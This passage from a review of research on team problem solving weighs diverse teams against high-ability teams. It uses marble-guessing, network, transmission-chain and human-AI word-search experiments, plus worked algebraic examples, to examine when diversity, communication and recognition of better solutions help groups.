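To test heuristic diversity, an experimenter could use the same software but let one partner only combine patterns and the other only alter them. The experimenter would compare these mixed pairs with pairs in which both partners could only combine and pairs in which both could only alter. Each person would have one tool, and the experimenter could measure how well people did alone with each. If the mixed pairs beat both kinds of uniform pair, the difference between the tools' individual merits could not explain it. A comparison with nominal pairs would show how much of the gain came from passing designs back and forth.

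Canham, Wiley and Mayer gave pairs of students lessons on probability. The design suits this question because partners could receive different lessons. Mixed pairs did better only on unfamiliar problems, which fits the prediction that diversity helps only on hard problems, but the lessons affected more than the students' methods.

### People and language models taking turns

A recent experiment on word guessing resembles relay search more closely than any of these. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, had players search for a hidden word, scoring each guess by how close it was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and in every round the player saw the best guess so far. When people and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash took rounds in random order, the best guess in each round averaged 87.8, higher than when only people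 or only the model played. The model alone averaged 65.3, while people playing without the model started more slowly than the mixed groups but caught up by the last two rounds. The model nearly always stayed close to the guess it received, even when that guess was poor, while people moved further away from poor guesses. To test whether any mixture would help, the researchers combined Gemini with another model, GPT-5.1, which averaged 64.1 alone. Together the two models averaged 72.8. This is evidence for the first claim, at least for machines, because the two were almost equally able and still did better together. Making the model's guesses more random did not help, so the gain probably did not come from randomness alone. The larger gain from adding people fits the idea that a greater difference in search method helps more, but people also have different knowledge and associations from the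 models, and they scored higher on their own. Li and colleagues did not vary search method separately from these differences, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gain it produced.

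## Experiments that set diversity against ability

The second claim is that a diverse team of less able people can beat a team of the most able individuals. In *Swarm intelligence in humans*, Krause, James and colleagues (2011) reported that groups of people who did badly alone could outperform equally large groups of people who did well alone, and that adding diversity to a group could help it more than adding expertise.

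The participants were visitors to a science museum, who estimated how many marbles were in a jar. They guessed individually, and the researchers later sorted them into groups and averaged each group's guesses. According to the University of Bath, more than 2,000 people took part, and the averages of randomly formed groups of more than 40 people were better than the best quarter of individual guesses. The same people also answered an abstract statistical problem, on which diversity did not beat ability, as Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) point out in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*

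### Averaging errors is not searching

The marble result follows from a piece of algebra. Let T be the true number of marbles, xᵢ each person's guess, x̄ the group's average guess and n the number of people. Then

(x̄ − T)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. This follows from writing each person's error as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T), squaring it and averaging over the group. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero.

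Suppose the jar holds 500 marbles. Both members of the able pair below guess closer to that number than either member of the weaker pair.

| | Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able pair | 540, 580 | 560 | 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Weaker pair | 390, 630 | 510 | 14,500 | 14,400 | 100 |

The weaker pair wins because one of its guesses is too low and the other too high, while the able pair's guesses are both too high. More variance doesn't always help. If the weaker pair's higher guess were 830 instead of 630, its variance would more than triple, but its average would be 610 and it would lose to the able pair.

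Krause and colleagues note that diversity is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of group success. If everyone guesses the same number, averaging gains nothing. If people guess independently, with a shared bias b and a variance of s² around it, the expected squared error of the average is b² + s²/n. Averaging 40 guesses therefore cuts the variance term to a fortieth of its value for one person but does not reduce b². A shared bias may well explain the failure on the statistical problem, since people who misjudge probabilities often do so in the same direction.

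Averaging doesn't require anyone to improve on another person's answer. It gave the pair 510, a number neither member proposed, but two print-shop schedules can't be averaged into a third. Guesses can also vary when people use the same method. Two visitors might both count the marbles along the base and up the side and multiply, yet guess 390 and 630 because each miscounted. The museum experiment therefore shows that choosing people for their individual accuracy can produce a worse group, but it doesn't test whether people with different heuristics help one another when they get stuck.

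### Able players with weaker partners

*When Collaboration Beats Ability*, a 2026 preprint, had people work together in pairs on an online game designed for the study. Some pairs had two high-ability players, and others had players of mixed ability. Each pair played in one of two environments, which differed in how much they encouraged collaboration. There were 280 pairs, 70 in each of the four conditions, which is enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations between any two conditions.

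Mixed pairs outperformed high-ability pairs in the environment designed to encourage collaboration. They took more collaborative actions and divided the work more often, which the researchers say explains their advantage. The researchers conclude that whether collaboration emerges depends on who is in the team and how much coordination the task demands.

A team with lower average ability did beat one with higher average ability here, but the experiment varied the players' skill. Suppose two people at the print shop both schedule by swapping neighbouring jobs, but one takes five minutes and the other takes twenty. If someone also has to load the paper, it is obvious who should do which job. Two fast schedulers might both work on the schedule and leave the press empty. The mixed pair would then do better even though its members use the same heuristic and get stuck on the same schedules. This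 could have happened in the game, and ruling it out would require a record of which solutions each player could improve. The mixed-ability pair also had an able member, so the result doesn't show that weaker players can do without one.

Differences in skill within a team don't reliably improve its performance. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2023) gave people different amounts of task-relevant training and had them work in pairs on a citizen-science task. The pairs gradually improved, but in most situations they did no better than individuals. In a field experiment with student companies, described in Innovation Growth Lab's *Smart or Diverse Start-up Teams?*, performance rose and then fell as the spread of ability within teams increased.

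### How much a team depends on its members' ability

Diversity can more easily outweigh ability if a team's results depend only weakly on its members' ability. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, found only a weak relationship between the two, and other psychologists have disputed that finding ever since.

In the first study, 40 groups of three worked on five kinds of task, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The researchers extracted a single factor from these scores as their measure of collective intelligence. It accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in this study and 44 per cent in a second study of 152 groups of two to five. Across both studies, a group's collective intelligence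 had a correlation of only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. Its correlation with members' average score on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test was 0.26. Some groups wore recording badges, and among these, collective intelligence tended to be lower when a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −0.41).

The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because with five tasks the first factor would account for at least 20 per cent of the variance even if the tasks were unrelated, and an average correlation of 0.28 brings it to about (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 = 42 per cent. Better evidence for the factor is that it predicted how well the groups in the first study then played checkers against a computer (a correlation of 0.52). Average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with the checkers score, which was not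 significant, but with 40 groups no correlation below about 0.31 would be.

The second study compared individuals and groups more directly. When 63 people did an architectural design task alone, their intelligence predicted their scores (0.33). When groups did the task, their members' average intelligence did not significantly predict the group scores (0.18). With samples of this size, the gap between 0.33 and 0.18 could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that working together makes ability matter less.

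Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from six studies and argued that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to them in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Bates and Gupta's criticism is more damaging to the case for discounting ability. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that individual intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups in Bates and Gupta's studies, whereas a correlation of 0.15 would account for about 2 per cent.

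The largest body of data comes from Woolley's side. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled the data from 22 studies, which covered 5,279 people and 1,356 groups. Their analysis strongly favoured the view that one general factor underlies how well a group does on different tasks. The way groups worked together predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill and then group composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), group process was about twice as important as individual skill.

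Rowe and colleagues object that these 22 studies were all the team's own, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. Their own experiment favoured two factors over one, though its 29 groups are too few to settle how many factors there are. A later analysis of the same 1,356 groups, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), also favoured dividing the ability into components. A general factor with three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried.

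Process and skill are also hard to compare because researchers measure process during the group tasks but measure members' intelligence with a separate test. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* explains that the software records members' activity during the tasks, and that researchers use these records to measure process. Typing a lot during the typing task will therefore tend to raise both a group's process score and its task score.

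Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of students only problems with a single correct answer: pattern puzzles, short arithmetic problems that invite a wrong first answer, and choosing the DVD player that best fits a customer's stated preferences. Members' average intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence, accounting for 42 per cent of the differences between pairs. The correlation is this high partly because the researchers measured individual intelligence with half of the same set of pattern puzzles that they gave to the pairs. Still, someone who sees the pattern can usually show it to a partner, so it makes sense that ability matters more on these problems than in a negotiation.

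Blanchard and colleagues also sorted the pairs into three types. In the 15 highest-scoring pairs, both members were able and confident. In another 33, members of moderate ability did much better together than their individual scores suggested. This second type may not show that teamwork made up for ability, because the researchers used the pairs' joint scores to sort them, which could pick out pairs that happened to do well. They did not compare people's ways of solving the problems.

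Even a correlation of 0.15 would not show that diversity of method matters. Most of the variation would remain unexplained, and perceptiveness, turn-taking, effort and luck could account for some of it. Woolley's chapter also lists moderate diversity of cognitive style as a source of collective intelligence, but it relies on the 98-team study, in which the inverted U is uncertain. On the room-assignment task, average skill mattered far more than skill diversity.

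### When each should win

Luan and colleagues used simulations to work out when ability or diversity should dominate. Their agents choose between two options, such as two flowers that might differ in nectar, using five yes-or-no cues, such as whether a flower has a strong odour. An agent checks one cue at a time until it finds one on which the flowers differ, then chooses the flower that the cue favours. "Take-the-best" agents check the cues from most to least reliable, while "minimalist" agents check them in random order. Each group decides by majority vote.

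A cue's validity is V = R / (R + W), where R is the number of correct choices it gives and W is the number of wrong ones, counting only pairs in which the two options have different values on that cue. The two environments in the table contain about the same total information, but it is spread differently among the cues. The third column is a rough calculation from the validities.

| Environment | Validity of the five cues | Lone take-the-best agent's lead over a lone minimalist | Which group wins |
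|---|---|---|---|
| Large differences | 86%, 71%, 60%, 57%, 54% | about 10 points | Take-the-best, even against 100 minimalists |
| Small differences | 71%, 70%, 69%, 68%, 67% | about 1 point | Minimalist, with five or more members |

In this simulation the take-the-best agents all know the correct cue order, so they always agree and a hundred of them do no better than one. The votes of a large group of minimalists reflect all the cues. Suppose the best cue favours flower A, the three weakest favour flower B, and the flowers are alike on the remaining cue. About three-quarters of the minimalists will vote for B, outvoting those who use the best cue. If we treat the cues as independent evidence, this majority is right about 80 per cent of the time in the second environment, but in the first A is the better flower about 72 per cent of the time.

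Diversity matters more than ability when information is spread evenly and the most able people have only a small advantage, but ability matters more when a few people know something that makes most other information unnecessary. Hong and Page's simulation resembles the first case in that its best solvers were only slightly better than the rest.

The human results fit this account fairly well, but only in hindsight, because nobody measured the validity of the cues people used. Diverse groups did better on the marble-jar task, where there are many rough ways to make an estimate and probably none is far better than the others. Ability mattered more on the statistical problem and on the reasoning problems in Blanchard and colleagues' study, where one line of reasoning leads to the answer and most others lead to wrong answers. To test the account properly, an experimenter could give people artificial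 cues with known validities, tell some groups the correct order and others nothing, and see whether the same groups still do better when the validities are made more equal.

The account doesn't explain why mixed pairs won the online game. Neither member of a pair can outvote the other, and the smallest minimalist group to win in the simulations had five members. The simulated agents also can't divide up the work, which the mixed pairs seem to have done well.

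Luan and colleagues also added random errors to the agents' information. This made every agent less accurate alone, but groups of five did better with a moderate amount of error than with none. All the take-the-best agents still followed the same rule in the same order, so, as with the miscounted marbles, the group gained from variety unrelated to heuristics.

### Whether the best searchers are alike

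Another simulation by Luan and colleagues suggests how top performers could come to use similar heuristics, as the third claim holds. Take-the-best agents had to learn the order of the cues from examples. When the cues were almost equally good, agents that had seen 10 to 50 examples learned slightly different orders, and groups of five of them beat groups of minimalists. Once every agent had learned the true order, each performed at its individual best, but they all searched the cues in the same order, and their groups again did worse than groups of minimalists. People who master a task may converge in the same way if it has one best method.

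Whether the most accurate people vary less than others in how they solve problems is largely an open question, because the human experiments described so far offer little direct evidence. Luan and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used take-the-best searched the cues in different orders, partly because their experience with the cues differed. These experiments show that people with the same general strategy can vary, but not whether the most accurate of them varied less than the others. Yahosseini and Moussaïd had data suited to this question, but they fitted a single rule to everyone.

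The room-assignment experiment is only weak evidence against the claim, because the researchers deliberately chose a measure of style that had little to do with skill. Another measure, such as whether people swap pairs of students or move one student at a time, might have distinguished the best performers from the others.

The marble guesses can't show whether the best guessers used similar methods. If the best guessers are all within 50 marbles of the truth, their guesses are within 100 marbles of one another, whatever methods they used. Likewise, people who solve any problem with one right answer give the same answer, even if they reached it differently.

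A better test would record how each person searches many landscapes alone. The experimenter would rank people on half the landscapes, then use the other half to compare their methods and the solutions where they get stuck, so that luck on a particular landscape doesn't decide whose methods count as the best. If the top twenty searchers got stuck at the same solutions more often than twenty people chosen at random, picking a team by ability would have the drawback that Hong and Page describe.

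## How much communication, and between whom

The fourth claim is that how members exchange solutions should not change whether a diverse team or a high-ability team does better. Experiments with people test this only indirectly, because they have mostly varied how members share solutions and left the mix of members to chance. Their results still matter because the diverse teams in Hong and Page's simulation had only a small lead, which a large enough effect of communication could outweigh.

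Unlike most working teams, participants in nearly all of these experiments had every solution scored by a computer, so they could see immediately whether someone else's was better than their own.

### Copying and the loss of alternatives

Suppose Ines and Omar are each scheduling the same fifteen jobs. After an hour, Ines has a schedule worth $800 that she can't improve. Omar's is worth only $600, but another hour of small changes would take it to $1,000. If he sees Ines's schedule now, he will probably drop his own and adopt hers. Their average rises from $700 to $800, but neither is still working on the schedule that would have reached $1,000. If they had compared schedules an hour later, Ines would have copied Omar instead.

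Contact can therefore improve a group's average solution while making its best one worse. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, use the term transient diversity for the variety of solutions members hold while the group is still working towards agreement. This diversity has to last long enough for members to explore the promising solutions, but it has to end for the group to settle on one. Smaldino and colleagues argue that anything that prolongs it will improve the final solution, though the group will take longer to reach it. Their examples include fewer links between members, less frequent contact, copying mistakes, and a reluctance to switch unless the other solution is much better. They allow exceptions for problems that people can solve by trial and error and for groups whose members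 have conflicting aims.

Their case rests mainly on computer models built on the optimistic assumptions that team members willingly share what they find and agree on which solution is better.

Smaldino and colleagues list diverse search strategies as another way to prolong transient diversity, but a team can have diverse strategies without diverse solutions, or the reverse. In relay search, every member works from the same solution, so the team has no variety of solutions, but it can still escape a local optimum if its members have different heuristics. Two people with the same heuristic can hold different solutions because they started in different places, but once one copies the other, they get stuck at the same point.

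If this reasoning is right, copying should harm a team of similar searchers more than a team of varied ones. Keeping people apart for a while would then help the similar team more and narrow the gap between the two. That would be a reason to doubt the fourth claim, but the experiments on contact were not designed to test it.

### Who sees whose solutions

Researchers can slow the spread of solutions by limiting whose work each person sees. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2005) had 112 groups of 5 to 18 students (median 12) guess numbers between 0 and 100. Each number had a hidden value of up to 50 points, and neighbouring numbers usually had similar values. After each of 15 rounds, students saw their own score, with some random error added, and the guesses and scores of the people they were linked to. Some problems had a single peak in value,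 while others had three, one somewhat higher than the rest.

The researchers compared four networks. In one, everyone saw everyone else's guesses. The other three had roughly equal numbers of links, arranged differently. The lattice was a ring with a few extra links between people two places apart. The small-world network was a ring with a few links to people further away, and the random network had no spatial order. The table gives the average number of steps between two people and the average share of people who were close to the highest peak.

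| Network | Steps between two people | Near the top, one peak | Near the top, three peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.00 | 82% | 53% |
| Random | 2.57 | 77% | 40% |
| Small-world | 2.61 | 80% | 67% |
| Lattice | 3.08 | 66% | 43% |

With one peak, the network could only help a group find the peak sooner. The lattice, where information had furthest to travel, did worst. With three peaks, the small-world groups did best. They took 3.5 rounds on average for a first member to reach the highest peak, compared with 5.1 for the fully connected groups.

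On the three-peaked problems in the 2005 study, the slowest network did worse than the fastest. The random network did worst of all, although its paths were almost exactly as long as those of the small-world network, so average path length alone would not have predicted the result. These figures don't fully support the claim that slower networks suit harder problems, though the study is often cited as evidence for it and *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) summarises it that way. Cliques don't explain the difference either, because only 9 per cent of the possible links between a person's contacts existed in the small-world groups, the lowest share of the four networks. Mason and colleagues may be right to credit the small-world network's combination of a ring's spatial order with a few shortcuts.

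The 2008 journal article *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* reports three experiments. In one, group members tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. The researchers concluded from the other two that the best network depends on the problem. Networks with local cliques had an advantage when the problem rewarded broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better when less exploration was needed.

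Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments and reached a different conclusion. Groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for the most valuable position, with each group connected by one of eight networks. People who could see others' results did better on average than people who searched independently. Groups in networks that spread information faster also did better than groups in slower ones, even though the researchers had given the map properties thought to favour slow networks.

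One explanation for this result is that people could jump from any position on the map to any other. As Derex and Boyd (2016) point out in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, a group stuck on a lower peak could therefore still find a better one with a single long jump. This helps to explain why Mason and Watts's result differs from Derex and Boyd's own, but not why it differs from those of the number-guessing experiments, where people could also jump anywhere by typing a different number.

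Part of the answer may be that people don't copy at a fixed rate. Mason and Watts found that people's decisions to explore or use a known solution depended on the network, strategic considerations and the relative value of the peaks. If the highest peak is worth much more than the others, someone on a lower peak has more reason to keep looking. Changing the landscape may therefore change how much people copy as well as how much copying harms their performance.

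The two conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. Among the three networks with equal numbers of links, the small-world network had shorter paths than the lattice and did better on both kinds of problem, as Mason and Watts would predict. The clearest disagreement is over the fully connected network, which did worse than the small-world network when there were three peaks.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports a data-science competition in which groups with inefficient networks, which spread information more slowly, outperformed groups with efficient ones in every trial. Their best solutions were also better, which matters most when a group can use only one. Participants could copy a neighbour's statistical model only when it scored higher than their own, and otherwise went on adjusting the one they had. This arrangement resembles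 the story of Ines and Omar. Copying always brought an immediate improvement, but giving up a weaker model meant losing whatever further adjustments might have made of it, which made a model harder to give up than a number or a map position.

### Simulated explanations of the disagreement

Three sets of simulations show how both results could arise. None of them used human participants.

In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) gave simulated agents different rules for learning from their neighbours. Slower networks did better when agents copied the best performer they could see, but faster networks did better when agents adopted the solution that most of their neighbours had (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *What Makes Groups Successful?*). Following the majority spreads new solutions slowly, because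 several people must adopt one before anyone else will. A fast network compensates for this delay, whereas copying the best spreads solutions too quickly unless the network is slow. This could explain the human results if Mason and Watts's participants tended to follow the majority, but confirming it would require fitting both rules to the participants' choices.

In *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity* (Pykälä, Dillion and Galesic, 2026), simulated groups competed, and those that performed well passed on their mixture of learning rules to the next generation. Copying the best and copying the majority could persist together. The balance between them shifted with the network and the complexity of the task, and no single mixture was best everywhere. The groups benefited from differences in how members learned from one another, a kind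 of diversity that Hong and Page left out.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, question whether copying is a good model of teamwork. In their simulation, agents can copy a neighbour who is doing better, or collaborate by combining their different skills to reach solutions they couldn't otherwise reach. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of agents working independently. Networks that spread information slowly worked better when copying dominated, and highly connected networks when agents mainly collaborated. In a highly connected network, agents could benefit from both by collaborating first and copying later.

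Participants in network experiments who see only a score and a finished solution can do little except copy or modify it. Team members who talk to each other can also ask how someone arrived at a schedule, or suggest a change that person would not have thought of. Network experiments may therefore make close contact look more harmful than it would be in such a team. However, Akçakır and colleagues built the benefit of collaboration into their agents, so their simulation can't be used to estimate how often people achieve it.

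### When discoveries have to be combined

Derex and Boyd designed a task in which losing variety is especially harmful. Participants mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. They began with six ingredients, which allow 56 mixtures if an ingredient can be used more than once. Two of those mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, which started a separate line of discoveries, A or B. Each line had three levels. To get further, a group had to combine the third discovery from line A with the third from line B.

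The participants worked in groups of six and had 72 trials each. In fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every trial. Partly connected groups were divided into three pairs, and partners saw each other's remedies. From the 36th trial, a member of one pair occasionally visited another pair. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, which makes 12 groups of each kind.

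| | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Completed line A | 50% | 92% |
| Completed line B | 33% | 67% |
| Completed both | 0% | 58% |

If the two arrangements were equally good, a split as uneven as seven of 12 groups against none would occur about once in 200 experiments. All seven groups that completed both lines then combined them.

The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone discovered a useful ingredient, others who could see it adopted it within two trials almost 70 per cent of the time. But each improvement along one line made the first steps along the other look less attractive. The fully connected groups found their best remedy after only 35 trials on average, and they didn't improve on it in the second half of the experiment.

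The pairs may all have searched in much the same way. Separation helped because it let them go in different directions by chance. In three of the twelve partly connected groups, all three pairs still followed the same line. That is the expected number if each pair was equally likely to choose A or B, since all three would then match a quarter of the time. In two other groups, pairs that had begun on different lines converged after they met, because the less successful pair switched. Different heuristics might make isolated pairs more likely to start in different directions, but Derex and Boyd did not sort people by method.

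The task also favours separation because anyone who saw a remedy could reproduce it perfectly. Derex and Boyd note that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups are more likely to lose skills that are hard to learn. They expect the best amount of contact to lie somewhere between isolation and full connection, but their experiment compared only two arrangements, so it can't show where.

### Breaks between contacts

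Team members can also see each other's solutions intermittently. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested this in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* with the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Each map had 25 cities, and participants worked in groups of three and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. In some groups, members could see the other two members' latest routes and distances in every round, and in others only in every third round. In the remaining groups, called nominal groups, members never saw each other's routes or distances.

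| | Constant contact | Every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33% | 48% | 44% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds spent near the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving from there | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The members of each group made 51 attempts in total. Under constant contact, well under half of these were different routes, and people's average route was good but they were less likely to improve it. Groups with intermittent contact had an equally good average route and found the shortest route more often. After adjusting for the map, practice and members' pretest ability, the odds of success under constant contact were about 0.41 times those under intermittent contact (95 per cent interval roughly 0.18 to 0.92). Constant contact was therefore probably worse, but it isn't clear by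 how much.

The last two rows show where the advantage came from. A person counted as near the shortest route if they had 22 or 23 of its 25 legs right and nobody in the group had found it yet. Multiplying the share of rounds spent there by the chance of improving gives about 0.5 per cent of all rounds for constant contact, 0.9 per cent for intermittent contact and 0.6 per cent for none. Constant contact brought people close to the answer more often, but they then mostly kept the route they had. People without contact kept trying new routes but came close less often.

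The largest improvements came in the rounds when members of the intermittent groups could see one another's work. Even a group's leader, who had no better route to copy, improved more in those rounds. A longer route can still contain a good stretch that the leader's route lacks. After two rounds apart, the other members' routes contained more of these stretches than under constant contact, and leaders made their routes more like their neighbours' when they could see them again. This is a form of complementarity between solutions, which doesn't require members to have different heuristics. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure whether they did.

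The difference between 48 per cent with intermittent contact and 44 per cent with no contact was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the quality of the best route. Intermittent contact clearly helped the average member, but the experiment gives no firm evidence that it improved the best of the three answers.

The benefit also depended on people being unable to save their work. In a second set of trials, participants could see their own best route so far and reload it with one click. Groups then tried about a quarter fewer routes, and they found the shortest route almost equally often whether contact was constant (39 per cent of trials), intermittent (39 per cent) or absent (38 per cent). Bernstein and colleagues point out that people's own saved solutions influence them in much the same way as other people's solutions do. Since almost anyone working on a computer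 can reopen an earlier version, scheduled breaks from colleagues may help real teams less than the main result suggests.

### Taking turns or working separately

In experiments on people, the closest equivalent to relay search is a transmission chain, where one person works on a problem and hands the result to the next. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains as Methods for Collective Problem-Solving*, compared chains of eight people with nominal groups of eight, whose members all started from the same solution and worked separately. The best result in each nominal group counted as the group's.

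Each solution was a combination of features, and a participant could change only three or six of them. On smooth problems, a feature's value depended on few of the others, so people could improve features one at a time. On rugged problems, the features affected one another heavily, which created many local optima. The table shows which method won and by how many points, using the midpoint of each published interval.

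| | Each person can change three features | Each person can change six |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth problem | Chains, by about 283 | Chains, by about 114 |
| Rugged problem | Separate solvers, by about 94 | Separate solvers, by about 104 |

On smooth problems, a person who can change only three features gets those right and can go no further. The next person in the chain gets some others right, and the good choices add up. People who worked separately could not combine their good choices. Chains lost much of their advantage when each person could change more features, because one person could then do more of the work alone.

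On rugged problems, the first person in a chain may leave the others with a solution they cannot improve. Suppose Ines raises a schedule's score from 50 to 80, and none of her colleagues can improve it further. Omar, starting from 50, would have reached 100. If they work separately, the shop can use Omar's schedule, but in a chain he starts from Ines's and never finds his own. Solvers A and C on the six-point ring, by contrast, did better with relay search. Which method works better depends on the landscape and on which solutions the members can improve.

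People also made worse use of the chain than simulated agents did. After trying a change that lowered the score, they went straight back to the better solution 89 per cent of the time and continued from the worse one 11 per cent of the time. Continuing from a worse solution can help someone leave a local optimum, but a chain's score was the score of its last member's final solution. If that person moved away from a good solution and ran out of tries, the whole group lost it. Adding members could therefore make a chain worse. Hong and Page's agents can't lose ground in this way, and they take repeated turns, whereas each person in these chains had only one. A team could avoid much of the loss by recording the best solution so far. Even without such losses, separate solvers did better than chains in Yahosseini and Moussaïd's simulations when the problem was rugged and each solver could change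 many features.

This experiment comes closer than the others to varying heuristics, because the features people could change determined which alternatives they could try next. Yahosseini and Moussaïd measured a group's diversity as the number of features that only one of two members could change, averaged over all pairs. More diverse groups did better under both methods, but diversity accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in scores among separate solvers and only about 1 per cent among chains. At face value, these results support the first claim and count against the fourth, since the value of diversity depended on how members exchanged solutions.

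However, the analysis seems to have combined people who could change three features with people who could change six. If there were ten features, as in the simulations, and the researchers assigned them at random, two people with three features each would differ on 4.2 features on average, and two people with six each would differ on 4.8. Groups whose members could change more features would therefore count as more diverse. They would also tend to score higher, particularly when members worked separately, because nobody could make up for the features a person was missing. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity may therefore come from being able to change more features. Comparing only groups whose members could change the same number of features would settle this.

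Chains of eight may also have had little to gain from further diversity. On the same assumptions, if each person can change three features, the chance that none of the eight can change a given feature is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent. Nearly every chain would therefore already have covered nearly every feature. Diversity might matter more in a chain of three, where that chance is 34 per cent.

### Passing on a solution or a rule

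People who work together can also tell one another how they search. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Perez and Derex, 2026) compared the effects of inheriting a solution and inheriting a heuristic. Each of the 400 participants had ten attempts to assign eight guests to eight rooms. Participants had to work out the guests' preferences about rooms and neighbours from the scores they received.

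The first person in each chain started with no help. Later participants received either a complete arrangement from the person before them or a rule of the form "X and Y must be neighbours". The table compares the first person with the next generation. The variety score is the average share of guests whose rooms differ between two arrangements by the same person.

| | No help | Received a solution | Received a heuristic |
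|---|---|---|---|
| Different arrangements tried, out of 10 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Variety of arrangements | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Guests in the same rooms as in the predecessor's arrangement | – | 58% | 15% |
| Total score over ten attempts | 5,156 | 6,081 | 5,959 |
| Score on the last attempt | 502 | 547 | 527 |

People who received a heuristic tried as many arrangements as those who had no help, while people who received a solution tried fewer. The room assignments of people given a heuristic overlapped with their predecessor's no more than expected by chance. Both kinds of help raised scores. The solution led to a slightly higher total score because people could use a good arrangement from the first attempt. On the last attempt, scores did not differ reliably between the two kinds of help, although the estimated score was higher with the solution.

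The contrast in exploration was larger in the third generation, where people tried an average of 7.1 arrangements after receiving a solution and 8.6 after receiving a heuristic. A growing share of people in the heuristic chains also passed on rules that raised the score, with no such trend in the solution chains. Total scores kept rising under both treatments, but scores on the last attempt did not detectably improve after the second generation, and nobody found the best arrangement. Greater exploration had not yet produced better final solutions, though it might in longer chains or with more attempts per person.

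A rule about two guests fits the definition of a heuristic because it narrows the arrangements a person will try next, but it also contains information about what the guests want. The result might be different for a pure search method, such as swapping pairs of guests, which contains no such information.

A team choosing between sharing solutions and sharing heuristics faces a trade-off that doesn't show up in a chain. If Ruth shows the others her schedule, they may all end up working on it, but each still has a different way of improving it. If she teaches them to swap the first and last jobs, they may keep their separate schedules for longer. But if they use her method in place of their own, they will start getting stuck where she does.

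## Whether members recognise and use each other's better solutions

Hong and Page's agents always recognise and adopt a teammate's improvement. In the communication experiments, a computer scored each proposal, but members of most working teams have to judge proposals themselves.

The six-point ring shows how much depends on this. Solver A averages 90 alone because it reaches 100 from half the starting points and gets stuck at 80 from the other half, where C can always find 100. Suppose C has one chance to propose the improvement, and A accepts it with probability q. The pair's expected score is

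½ × 100 + ½ × (80 + 20q) = 90 + 10q.

The pair gains the full 10 points if A always accepts the other member's better solutions. If A never does, the pair does no better than A alone, however well the two heuristics complement each other.

A could also accept a worse solution. Suppose that whenever A is at 100, C wrongly proposes the point worth 80, and A accepts with probability r. The expected score is then 90 + 10(q − r). The pair gains nothing if A accepts every proposal or rejects them all, so it benefits only if A can tell better solutions from worse ones.

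Poor recognition also lowers a diverse team's score more, because more of that score comes from teamwork. In Hong and Page's typical run, teamwork added 9.1 points for the ten random solvers and 6.1 for the ten best. If each team achieved only a fraction s of its gain, the random team would score 85.6 + 9.1s and the best team 87.1 + 6.1s. The random team would then score higher only if s were above one half.

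### When a member can prove the answer

People are good at recognising a better answer when someone can show them why it is right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* with a puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

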